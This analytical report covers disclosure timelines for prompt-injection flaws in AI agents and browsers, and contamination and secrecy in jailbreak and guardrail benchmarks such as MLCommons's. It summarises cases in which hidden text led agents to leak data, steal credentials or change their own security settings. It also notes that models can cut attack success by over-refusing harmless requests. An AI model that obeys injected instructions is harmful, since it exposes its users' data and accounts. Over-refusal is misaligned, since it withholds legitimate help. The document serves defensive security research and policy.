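*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a vendor that decides when to release its patch. The vendor pays the full cost of patching quickly but bears only part of its customers' losses, so it tends to patch later than would be best for everyone. Publication brings more attacks, which make a late patch more expensive for the vendor, so a deadline for publication makes it patch sooner.

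An example with invented numbers shows how this works and how it can go wrong. Suppose that patching a flaw in *t* days costs the vendor $1,440,000/*t*. Users lose $1,000 a day to the few attackers who know the flaw until it is published, then $10,000 a day until the patch arrives. The vendor compensates customers for a tenth of all losses.

| Flaw published on | Vendor patches on | Total cost to vendor and users |
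|---|---|---|
| No fixed date | Day 120 | $132,000 |
| Day 45 | Day 45 | $77,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 38 | $147,000 |

With no deadline, the vendor waits until day 120, when another day's delay would cost it as much as it saves. With a 45-day deadline, it finishes on the last day. With a 30-day deadline, the vendor accepts eight days of heavy losses because hurrying further would cost it more, and the total cost is higher than with no deadline. A deadline helps only if the vendor can meet it at a reasonable cost.

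*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) examined real patches using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws, and found that disclosure leads vendors to release patches sooner. All of this evidence concerns conventional software, where a patch is nearly always possible.

### Eight embargoes

The earliest case below is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that an attacker could extract internal data without the victim clicking anything. Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to Information Security Buzz.

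Three cases come from Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher who published 29 posts in August 2025, nearly all of them about flaws in AI agents. The three posts used here, *Claude Code*, *GitHub Copilot* and *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, are about coding agents and appeared on his blog, Embrace The Red. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* dates the Devin post to 6 August. The other two dates in the table are inferred from the posts' places in the daily series, which Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists in order.

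The same month, the browser company Brave disclosed a flaw in Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes how text hidden in a web page could make Comet act in the user's logged-in accounts.

The other three cases became public in 2026. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that researchers hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft that work inside GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The first report went to Anthropic, and only Daily AI Bites' *BROKEN*, a weaker source, gives its date. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) covers a flaw in Amazon's programming tool. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) covers a way around a ChatGPT setting meant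 to stop data leaks. Neither Hacker News article gives the date of the private report, so the table counts from the date of the fix in those two cases.

| Product and finder | Reported | Fixed | Published | Days secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (Aim Security) | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 131 to 161 |
| Devin (Rehberger) | 6 April 2025 | No fix confirmed | 6 August 2025 | 122 |
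| Claude Code (Rehberger) | 26 May 2025 | 6 June 2025 | 11 August 2025 | 77 |
| GitHub Copilot (Rehberger) | 29 June 2025 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2025 | 44 |
| Comet (Brave) | 25 July 2025 | 13 August 2025, incompletely | 20 August 2025 | 26 |
| Claude Code Security Review (Guan) | October 2025 | Warning added in November 2025 | 15 April 2026 | 166 to 196 |
| Kiro (Mindgard) | Not given | 15 January 2026 | 27 August 2026 | At least 224 |
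| ChatGPT Lockdown Mode (Check Point) | Not given | 18 September 2026 | 5 November 2026 | At least 48 |

The embargoes range from 26 days to at least 224. The median is 99.5 days for the six flaws whose date or month of report is known. Including the other two leaves the median at 99.5 if Check Point reported its flaw shortly before the fix, but could raise it to about 142 if Check Point reported it much earlier. Only the Comet and GitHub Copilot flaws became public within CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure deadline.

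Much of the delay came after the fix. Rehberger published the Claude Code flaw 66 days after Anthropic fixed it, and the Kiro flaw stayed unpublished for 224 days after Amazon's update. Project Zero would have waited 30 days, to give users time to install the patch. But Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and Claude Code updates itself. Publishing soon after such fixes would expose few users of the repaired product, but it might expose users of other products with the same weakness. That is a better reason to wait, provided that somebody warns the makers of those products in the meantime.

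The eight cases are not a random sample. All of them were eventually published, so the table leaves out flaws that a vendor bought and never mentioned, as well as those still under embargo. This probably makes the median too short. On the other hand, the table also leaves out flaws that researchers posted without telling the vendor first, which had no embargo. Journalists also prefer dramatic flaws in famous products, which vendors may fix faster than others.

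### Repairing a product without repairing its model

In the Claude Code and GitHub Copilot cases, a model followed instructions in text that it should have treated as data, but the damage depended on what the product allowed the model to do. Claude Code ran certain network commands without asking the user, and GitHub Copilot could change its own security settings. Rehberger proposed that Claude Code ask for permission before running those commands. Engineers can make a change like that in days, so a 90-day deadline suits it.

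Such a change does not make the model better at distinguishing instructions from data. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit software security group, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that Lockdown Mode switches off or limits tools that an attacker could use to extract data. OpenAI's help page, quoted by Willison (2026) in *OpenAI Help*, adds that it does not stop injections from appearing in what ChatGPT reads. The flaw Check Point found was in how ChatGPT displayed web pages, so OpenAI could fix it like any other software bug. If Check Point had instead reported that ChatGPT sometimes obeys text in documents, OpenAI could not have promised a date for a fix.

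In the example with invented numbers, a weakness with no patch is the worst case, because publication raises daily losses tenfold and they stay there unless users protect themselves. Disclosure without a fix is therefore most useful when it includes a precaution users can take. For example, after Cognition, the maker of Devin, had left several queries unanswered, Embrace The Red published *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* anyway. The post recommended restricting the agent's internet access by default.

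It can also be hard to tell when a flaw has been fixed. Perplexity first patched Comet two days after Brave's report, and Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. Brave's final test on 13 August suggested the flaw was closed, but further testing after publication showed it was not. In October, Brave found that Comet also followed instructions in nearly invisible text in screenshots, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*.

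Microsoft's Copilot products have had a similar series of flaws. The Next Web reports that the security company Varonis told Microsoft in August 2025 about an attack called Reprompt, which stole data after one click on a link, and that Microsoft patched it in January 2026. In June, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another one-click attack, on the business version. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Varonis found a third flaw, which used a crafted link, and that Microsoft patched it in August. Each new flaw starts a new embargo, but secrecy about the later flaws is less useful because an attacker who has read about the first already knows where to look for the next.

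One of Project Zero's main arguments for deadlines also applies poorly to prompt injection. The team argues that publishing an unfixed flaw hardly helps attackers, because its reports usually cover only one step of an attack and anyone able to build the rest could have found another flaw. A prompt injection is often a complete attack in plain English, so a criminal with few skills may be able to copy it. However, attackers may already have known about the GitHub Copilot flaw, since Rehberger names two other researchers who found it independently and Microsoft said it was already tracking the problem.

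The best compromise is probably to publish the description and the attack text on separate dates. Researchers could name the affected product and describe the possible damage and any precautions by a fixed deadline, even if the model's weakness has no fix. They could hold back the attack text until it no longer works or an outside body decides that publishing it would do little harm.

Some security researchers think 90 days is now too long for any serious flaw. OODA Loop's *the 90 day disclosure policy is dead* (May 2026) argues that language models have made finding and exploiting flaws so fast that companies should patch every critical one immediately. An article by Melissa Hathaway, whose abstract appears in Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), calls for governments and vendors to coordinate patches and invest in automated repair. Both arguments are strong for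 product flaws, but a shorter deadline would not fix a weakness in a model that nobody knows how to repair.

### When one attack works on several developers' products

Nobody was responsible for warning everyone about the flaw in the hijacked GitHub agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Aonan Guan used prompt injection to steal passwords and keys from all three companies' agents. According to Daily AI Bites, Guan went to Anthropic first and tested the other two later. All three paid bounties, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, the public identifier that lets users track a flaw. A fourth company with a similar agent would have had no warning until Lyons's article appeared in April 2026.

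Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties and asks makers not to share them unnecessarily. It has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Those are good reasons not to tell a maker's large customers early, but they apply less to another developer whose own product has the flaw, because that developer has to fix it.

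Telling several developers tends to lengthen the embargo. Project Zero made an exception for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors from several manufacturers, and kept them private for 216 days. The embargo on a weakness in AI models could last much longer if every developer waits for the slowest one to fix it. The finder should therefore set one publication date for everyone at the start and extend it only for a developer that can show progress.

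Laboratories have sometimes warned competitors about attacks directly. Before Anthropic published *Many-shot jailbreaking* in April 2024, it briefed other AI developers in confidence. The attack uses the very long inputs that newer models accept, and it worked on models from several companies. Anthropic gave up a small advantage, because its rivals could start on their defences before the attack became public. But the decision was Anthropic's alone, and a laboratory under more commercial pressure might have kept quiet.

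### Commercial reasons for silence and for publicity

A vendor gains little from publicity about a flaw it has already fixed. Amazon says it fixed Kiro shortly after Mindgard's report. But the flaw never received a CVE number, and for seven months users with old versions had too little reason to update. It isn't clear whether Amazon or Mindgard caused the delay in disclosure. After Guan's report, Anthropic added a warning to its documentation that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks", according to Daily AI Bites. Customers who had already installed the tool were unlikely to see the warning.

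A vendor can also deny that a report describes a flaw. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* records that Microsoft said the behaviour was consistent with the intended design of a feature that lets users mark a folder as trusted. Microsoft still asked to see Tenable's article before publication. Tenable sent the draft on 20 October 2025 and said it had reproduced the problem that afternoon. Two days later, Microsoft said it was passing the data to its engineers.

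Microsoft had some basis for its position, since someone who trusts a malicious folder has made a mistake that software can't always prevent. But a vendor that calls something intended behaviour should not expect researchers to keep it secret. Under Project Zero's sensible rule, if a vendor declines to fix a flaw, the team ends the embargo, publishes the details and treats the flaw as an ordinary bug. The rule needs an exception for models, because a developer may agree that a weakness is serious but decline to promise a fix when none exists.

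Researchers and security firms have the opposite incentive. They need attention, and they choose when to publish. Rehberger held his Claude Code post for a month-long series, which Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) presents as a way to raise awareness and expose unresponsive vendors. The series probably made more people take prompt injection seriously than 29 scattered posts would have. But earlier publication could have helped anyone building a similar agent in June or July.

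Security companies also advertise through disclosure. They give flaws names such as EchoLeak and SearchLeak, and Mindgard's chief marketing officer explained the Kiro flaw to The Hacker News. Some companies protect their own customers first, as Trend does with its filters, so they gain from a long embargo, as 0DIN does.

Brave had a further interest, because it was developing its own AI browsing assistant when it tested Comet. The shortest embargo in the table is therefore the one where the finder competes with the product's maker. Brave did give a week's notice and waited until the flaw appeared to be fixed. Its disclosures may also have improved rival products. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its Atlas browser. This is Brave's own account, but OpenAI could not have used recommendations that Brave had kept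 private.

### What the laboratories commit to

Google has the clearest rules for flaws it finds in other companies' software. Project Zero's deadlines and early notices also cover Big Sleep, its project with Google DeepMind. OpenAI's policy for flaws it finds in others' software, published in June 2025, deliberately sets no fixed disclosure timetable by default. This gives software makers time for difficult repairs but also lets them put off easy ones.

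AI laboratories handle flaws in their own products inconsistently, even within one company. Anthropic rated Rehberger's Claude Code report as high severity, fixed the flaw in 11 days and assigned a CVE number. It paid Guan $100 for a report on a related tool but did not assign a CVE number. Microsoft issued CVE numbers for EchoLeak and SearchLeak, but its subsidiary GitHub paid Guan $500 and published nothing.

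Smaller companies often have no disclosure rules. Piao, Li and Woods, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established disclosure policy or channel. A researcher who finds a prompt injection flaw in one of those vendors' products has to guess whom to contact and how long to wait before publishing. If the vendor does not answer, the researcher alone sets the deadline.

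## Public test sets, contamination and the MLCommons hidden benchmark

Many holders of attack data argue that publishing it would spoil a test through benchmark contamination, which occurs when test items or close copies of them appear in a system's training data. Lakera gives this reason for hiding PINT's inputs, and Gray Swan gives it for keeping its benchmark private.

### How publication spoils a test

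The most obvious way to spoil a test is to train on its items. Suppose a test has 100 attacks, and a detector catches 60% of attacks it has never seen. If its developer trains it on 50 of the test items until it has memorised them, it will catch those 50 and 30 of the others. It will score 80%, but it will still catch only 60% of attacks from elsewhere. The developer may not know that the training data included test items, because laboratories train models on text gathered from the web, where public test sets are easy to find.

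Near copies have much the same effect and are harder to spot. People translate or reword test items, or ask a language model for variations, and publish the results as a new dataset. Removing exact matches from the training data will leave most of these copies in.

Many tests use one language model to judge whether another model's response is harmful. If that judge is public, a developer can also run its own model's responses through it and train the model to write responses that pass. The score then improves even if the judge misses real harm.

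Finally, a classifier can learn to recognise where messages come from instead of which ones are attacks. If all the attacks in its training data come from a password game and all the harmless messages are office emails, it can score almost perfectly by telling games from emails. It will score just as well on new items from the same two sources, but may miss an attack hidden in an email.

Keeping the test items secret prevents developers from training on them directly and makes near copies in the training data unlikely. Developers can still tune their models to a public judge, and the items will still resemble the training data in style if they come from a source that developers already train on.

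### Tests from familiar sources

Familiar sources can have a large effect. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the AI security vendor Zenity, combined 18 public datasets into about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin then trained simple classifiers on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a prompt.

The usual way to test such a classifier is cross-validation. The tester shuffles all the data, trains on four fifths of it, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every item has been tested once. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, this gave an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains on every dataset except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The AUROC fell to 0.912. The classifier's chance of ranking a random harmless prompt above a random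 attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across the four language models Fomin compared this way, the AUROC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

The effect varied a lot between datasets. On Mosscap, the red-teaming data that Lakera published, accuracy was 99.5% when the classifier had trained on other Mosscap prompts and 79.4% when it had not. On the SafeGuard dataset, accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points.

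Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Since 11 of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, recognising the dataset is often enough to tell whether a prompt is an attack. But this can't fully explain the gap in accuracy, because a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that contain a good mix of both. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets made almost no difference. Fomin therefore does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Repetition within datasets may contribute too. HiddenLayer complained that Mosscap is repetitive, and cross-validation puts similar attempts in both the training and test data.

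The AUROC of 0.912 pools scores from many classifiers, one for each missing dataset, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. This could lower the AUROC even if each classifier ranked its own prompts well. The result also depends on the choice of datasets, and a customer's traffic may resemble a detector's training data more or less than these datasets did.

Still, the experiment shows that hiding a test's items is not enough to make its scores reliable. The classifiers in the cross-validation never trained on the items used to test them, yet their scores were too high. A vendor whose training data comes from the same source as a hidden test, as Lakera's does with PINT, has an advantage even if the items stay secret.

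### New prompts that were also harder

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a much larger fall. Young tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and only 33.8% of the new ones, a gap of 57.2 points. Young reports gaps for nine guardrails, and all nine did worse on the new prompts, by at least 6.5 points.

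These accuracies are hard to compare because the two sets contain different proportions of harmless prompts. By the paper's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that allowed every prompt would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one.

The share of attacks each guardrail classified correctly is a better guide. It can be estimated from the published accuracies, although it is somewhat uncertain how the guardrails did on the ten harmless new prompts.

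| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Attacks classified correctly, public | Attacks classified correctly, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | About 90% | 29% to 36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | About 84% | 37% to 45% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | About 22% | 19% to 27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard missed a far larger share of the new attacks than of the public ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B did about equally badly on both, so its reported gap of 26 points comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts. A small gap doesn't by itself show that a model is accurate. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest gap, but it classified only 56% of the public prompts correctly.

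Contamination might explain Qwen3Guard's fall, but the new prompts also differ in kind. Many of the public ones ask for something harmful in plain words, while Young wrote the new ones to sound professional, for instance like part of a company's security review or a research project. The new prompts would probably be harder even for a guardrail that had never seen the public ones. Public prompts can also be hard. Across all ten guardrails, the error rate was 57% on a collection of jailbreaks that people had used in 2022 and 2023.

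Young acknowledges that the results do not prove contamination, and gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new set. To separate contamination from difficulty, someone would have to write new prompts in the style of the published ones and compare the two.

Young withheld the detailed attack templates to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check most of the labels. One example of the harder prompts is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. Plenty of harmless users might ask that, so a guardrail that allowed it would not obviously be wrong. Two or more annotators agreed closely on the labels, but they may have shared a view of what counts as an attack.

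### A score of zero on a different task

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report the largest gap between test scores. A detector from the company ProtectAI had an F1 score of 1.000 on one test and 0.000 on another. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Neves and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the detector had memorised public data. They work for Quickium Technology, which makes GuardNet, a competing detector.

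A language model wrote the first test's 50 prompts, and Neves and colleagues acknowledge that it may have reproduced well-known attacks. A good detector could get a perfect score on so few familiar examples without memorising any of them.

The second test, JBB-Behaviors, consists of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, without the disguises and suffixes that turn requests into jailbreaks. There is little reason for a detector built to recognise prompt injection to flag them, because a person who openly asks for something forbidden isn't trying to override any instructions.

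Fomin's results support this explanation. The ProtectAI detector flagged none of the plain harmful requests, but it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and every attempt to extract a password. The score of zero therefore mostly shows that Neves and colleagues tested the detector on a task it was not built for. Fomin's finding that it caught only 8% of indirect prompt injections is a better reason for concern. Even that result may be partly unfair, since Fomin had to flatten whole conversations into plain text before the detector could read them.

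The F1 of zero also cannot be the detector's best F1 across all thresholds, as Neves and colleagues describe it. Flagging all 200 prompts would catch every harmful request and be right half the time, for an F1 of 0.67. The detector's AUROC of 0.600 is more informative and a little better than chance. GuardNet's own F1 fell from 0.923 to 0.714, not far above the 0.67 for flagging everything.

### Exposure that also improves the defence

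Training a model on a test's contents can make it more resistant to attack as well as raise its score. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether newer models resist jailbreaks better only because their developers had trained them on HarmBench, a public set of harmful goals released in early 2024. They trained two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench.

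They then attacked the models with 13 jailbreak methods, using both HarmBench's goals and a new set chosen to overlap with them as little as possible in wording and meaning. The attack success rate here is the share of attempts that got a harmful response from the model.

| Goals | Before training | After training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.0% | 32.1% | 27.9 points |
| New set | 58.7% | 32.6% | 26.1 points |

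These falls are in percentage points, although Xu and colleagues write them as percentages. In relative terms, attack success fell by a little under half on each set.

Nearly all of the improvement carried over to the new goals, and only 1.8 points of it were specific to HarmBench. If the models had merely memorised HarmBench, attack success on the new goals should have stayed near 59%. HarmBench was still spoiled as a test in one sense, because nobody could have known from its score alone that the gain was real, and Xu and colleagues needed new goals to find out.

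For all 13 methods, the published post-training results for Mistral on HarmBench's goals are identical to those for Qwen on the new goals, which is probably a copying error. Without those two columns, attack success still falls by about 20 points for Qwen on HarmBench and 18 for Mistral on the new goals, so the pattern still holds, but the precise figures may be wrong. Xu and colleagues also report no check on whether the trained models refused more harmless requests, and a model can easily lower attack success by refusing more requests of all kinds.

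The experiment also changed only the attacker's goals and used the same jailbreak methods in both tests, so the models might do worse against a new method. HarmBench is a list of those goals, not of jailbreaks, so the result is only indirect evidence about the value of a shared attack corpus.

### What MLCommons tests

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tries to avoid contamination in its jailbreak benchmark by publishing its method and hiding most of the test. The benchmark starts with 264 plain harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026). MLCommons sends each request to a model unchanged, then disguises it with known jailbreak techniques and sends it again. It prepared twelve attacks but left one out of the results because its automated judge could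 not assess the responses properly.

The judge gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for giving practical help. A 2 on either makes the response unsafe, except for privacy and sexual content, where only the practical help score counts. The "resilience gap" is the share of unsafe responses under attack minus the share without an attack. If a model gives unsafe responses to 10% of plain requests and 30% of disguised ones, its gap is 20 percentage points.

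Models also get a grade relative to a reference model. A model is "Very Good" if its rate of unsafe responses is at most half the reference rate, and "Poor" if it is at least three times the reference rate. Only "Excellent" has an absolute standard, an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less.

When MLCommons tested eight open-weight models, attacks raised the average share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase was largest for the hazards that models handled best without attacks. For violent crime, the unsafe share rose from 1.56%, or three of 192 responses (24 per model), to 16.67%. Role-play and template attacks were the most successful category, with 35.7% of responses unsafe.

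The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues call this comparison preliminary, and it depends on the size cutoff of 31 billion parameters. Gemma 4 31B, which had a negative gap, counts as large. If it had counted as small, the average gap for the small models would have been below 16 points.

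The negative gaps are hard to interpret because the published results don't show what caused them. A model might have recognised the attack and refused, or it might have failed to understand the disguised request. The judge might also have missed harm in an encoded response.

### What is public and what is hidden

| Part | Public | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | The set of about 12,000 from which MLCommons chose them | Which attack it applied to which request |
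| Attacks | The types of attack, with average results for most | The particular attacks, the disguised prompts and the code |
| Judge | The scoring rules, the stages and the measured error rates | The models it uses, their instructions and the thresholds |
| Results | Each model's overall grade and gap | Each model's results by hazard and by type of attack |
| Evidence | Totals and averages | Full responses, human labels and scoring records |

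Maple and colleagues say secrecy is meant to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from training on the test. The second reason is stronger, because all the attacks come from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so an attacker could find the same techniques elsewhere. However, MLCommons looked for the most effective configuration of each technique, and those settings might save an attacker some work.

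MLCommons also hides the judge, which most of the earlier hidden tests did not need to do. This is sensible, since a developer with a copy of the judge could tune a model against it without seeing a prompt. But the plain requests come from a public practice set, so any developer can train a model to refuse all 12,000. The HarmBench experiment suggests that this would make the model look better and might also make it safer. MLCommons plans to draw the requests from its private official set instead.

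Testing a closed model could also expose the prompts, because the tester has to send them to the developer's servers. A developer that keeps its logs could collect the whole test in one run. MLCommons avoided this by testing only open-weight models, which it could run without going through their developers, so this version has no results for the closed models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Later versions are supposed to include closed models, and will need contracts or technical controls to keep the prompts secret.

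Maple and colleagues justify hiding the test by citing BenchRisk, a 2025 framework for assessing how benchmarks can fail. They report its finding that most public benchmarks have "near-zero longevity", so their scores soon stop being informative. At least five people worked on both BenchRisk and the MLCommons benchmark, so the finding is not independent support for the design. It is also about benchmarks in general. In the HarmBench experiment, scores on a public benchmark were almost equal to scores on new goals, even after training on the benchmark.

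### Error rates that do not fit the results

MLCommons deserves credit for publishing its judge's error rates, but they are among the things outsiders can't check. On human-labelled responses, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

The judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark than on the labelled set. If it had flagged 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of unsafe ones, as it did on the labelled set, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark responses, even if all of them were safe. It flagged only 18.65% of responses under attack and 11.08% without an attack.

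One possible explanation is that the labelled set of 859 responses to jailbreaks, based on 15 requests, had fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge. If so, the published error rates do not show how many responses the benchmark counted as unsafe by mistake. An outsider could work this out in an afternoon with the responses and labels, but without them cannot tell whether the true rate under attack is closer to 10% or 25%.

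The labels are also open to question. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on which were unsafe, but one person labelled nearly all the rest. MLCommons argues that comparing every model with the same reference cancels out part of the judge's error. This works only if the judge makes similar mistakes on every model, and Maple and colleagues accept that its mistakes may differ. They withheld each model's results by hazard partly because they could not calculate reliable margins of error for them.

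### A consortium's test and a competitor's test

An outsider has better reason to trust MLCommons than to trust a vendor that tests its own product against competitors' products, as Lakera does with PINT. MLCommons has no entry of its own in the ranking. It chose the models by a written rule, taking the most downloaded ones on Hugging Face with at most one per developer in each size group, which makes it hard to leave out a model that might embarrass someone. It gave developers 14 days' notice. They could refuse publication only if the model's licence or terms forbade benchmarking, and none refused.

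It also disclosed a mistake that almost no outsider could have found. One of the attacks used Qwen2.5-7B to write its prompts, although MLCommons meant to exclude from the tests any model that had helped create attacks. Staff noticed only afterwards. They kept both the model and the attack in the results and calculated that the error could not have changed the model's grade.

MLCommons is not fully independent of the companies it tests. Employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm co-wrote the paper, and two of the eight models tested are Google's. There is no evidence that this affected the results, and both Google models had to pass the same selection rule as the others. Still, Maple and colleagues do not list who has seen the hidden prompts. A firm whose staff had seen them could train its models on them or learn which kinds of attack to prioritise.

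"Authorized auditors" and trusted researchers can see the full evidence, but MLCommons decides who qualifies. The paper mentions one such check, in which a member organisation reviewed the attack code. A member can catch technical errors, but is not the best judge of whether the consortium has favoured its members. An auditor from a university or public body, with permission to publish criticism, would be more convincing.

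Secrecy can also conceal poor coverage. MLCommons names the eight categories of attack it covers, so readers can see that the benchmark has no long conversations, images or AI agents, but not whether the single attack used for a category is a strong example. A weak encoding attack would make models look resistant to encoding attacks in general. If the test were public, somebody could try a stronger attack.

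### Partial remedies

A small public sample lets outsiders check the quality of the items without revealing the rest of the test. The sample has to be random, unlike Lakera's public version of b3, which contains deliberately weaker attacks. If 10% of a test's labels are wrong, a random sample of 50 items has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only 2% are wrong, it has about a 36% chance of missing them all. A sample is therefore good at exposing careless labelling, but it can more easily miss a few items chosen to favour one product.

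Rotation means regularly replacing some test items, so that developers gain less from having seen the old ones. Maple and colleagues mention JBDistill, a method that generates new prompts to avoid contamination. But after rotating items, scores from different versions may not be comparable. MLCommons reported an average gap of 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0, but it had changed the models, requests, attacks and judge, so nobody can tell from these figures whether models became safer. The usual solution is to run both versions on a few of the same models and change only part of the test at a time. MLCommons plans more attacks, new requests and a new judge for version 1.1, but gives no fixed timetable for replacing items after that.

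Delayed release works well with rotation. Once a test's owner retires an item, they can publish it with the responses and labels, which lets outsiders check old results and gives defenders more training data. Some retired attacks might still be too dangerous to publish, but the owner should withhold only those. MLCommons says it will keep the version 1.0 attack prompts private until it has moved to private requests, but it has not promised to publish them then.

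With third-party custody, an outside body holds the test and runs it on every product. This is the best protection against favouritism, since no vendor sees the items or chooses when to run them. It does not guarantee good items. Someone also has to pay for the staff and computing, and if the vendors do, the custodian may be reluctant to offend them. The custodian also has to receive each product in a form it can run privately, or the prompts will end up in the vendors' logs.

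### Hiding a test and hiding training data

A test item is useful only while the developers being tested don't have it. Publishing it makes it less useful even to them, because they lose a way to measure how good their systems are. A training example, by contrast, still helps its owner block attacks after others have a copy, although the owner may lose a commercial advantage.

A hidden test also needs far less data than the collections in earlier sections, which hold hundreds of thousands or millions of records. MLCommons uses only 264 requests and eleven attacks for its results, and a larger test might need a few thousand items. The owner of 100,000 attacks could keep a random 2,000 as a private test and publish the other 98,000. The risk of contamination justifies hiding only those 2,000, although concerns about misuse, privacy or income might justify hiding the rest.

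The published attacks may include near copies of the hidden ones, so the owner should remove these from one side of the split. The hidden set should also include attacks from sources that do not appear in the published data. Otherwise, as in Fomin's experiment, developers who train on the published data will get scores that overstate how well their systems handle unfamiliar attacks, even if every test item has stayed secret.

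A developer can protect its users almost as well without seeing a test set, as long as it learns its score and what kinds of attack it missed. But without another firm's training data, it can leave its users exposed to attacks that the other firm already knows how to stop. A company that cites contamination as its reason for not publishing its attacks should therefore be able to say which of them it uses as a test.

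## Experiments on what shared attack examples do for defenders and attackers

How much a firm gains from another firm's attack examples depends on what it already has. Researchers have measured that gain several times since 2024, but they have much less evidence on how much attackers gain from reading the same examples.

### One example of each attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defender can learn from a single successful jailbreak. The researchers used six types of attack, including PAIR and requests written in code. For each type, they showed a language model one example and had it summarise the tactic, then make 1,000 attempts at writing similar attacks with other harmful requests. They then retrained Llama Guard 2, a guardrail classifier from Meta, on these variants and on harmless messages from real users. The classifier screened inputs to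 three models, including GPT-4o.

An attack counted as successful if it got past the classifier and the model gave a harmful answer. The success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same six types. Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions of each type, such as requests in Morse code when the classifier had trained on other codes, and the success rate on these fell by 93.6%.

Much of the improvement came from the variants. Across both test sets, 12% of attacks succeeded when the classifier trained only on repeated copies of the one example of each type, compared with about 1.3% when it trained with the variants. A defender that has one example can therefore use computing power, rather than more data from other firms, to get much of the remaining benefit.

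This suggests that a firm could help others a lot by sharing one working example of each type of attack and withholding the rest. Sharing so little would not be much safer than sharing everything, though, because attackers can also use a language model to turn one example into hundreds.

Peng and colleagues report only a small rise in refusals of harmless messages. But the harmless test messages came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that also supplied the training data, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably helped keep the rise small. They also made the altered attacks themselves, whereas real attackers would keep changing an attack until it beat the retrained classifier.

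### Results from later attacks

Anthropic repeated the experiment on attacks that people wrote while red-teaming its Constitutional Classifiers. It split about 16,000 prompts into an earlier and a later half and trained a classifier on variants of the earlier attacks, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The later attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. The people who wrote them never faced the retrained classifier, so they could not adapt to it.

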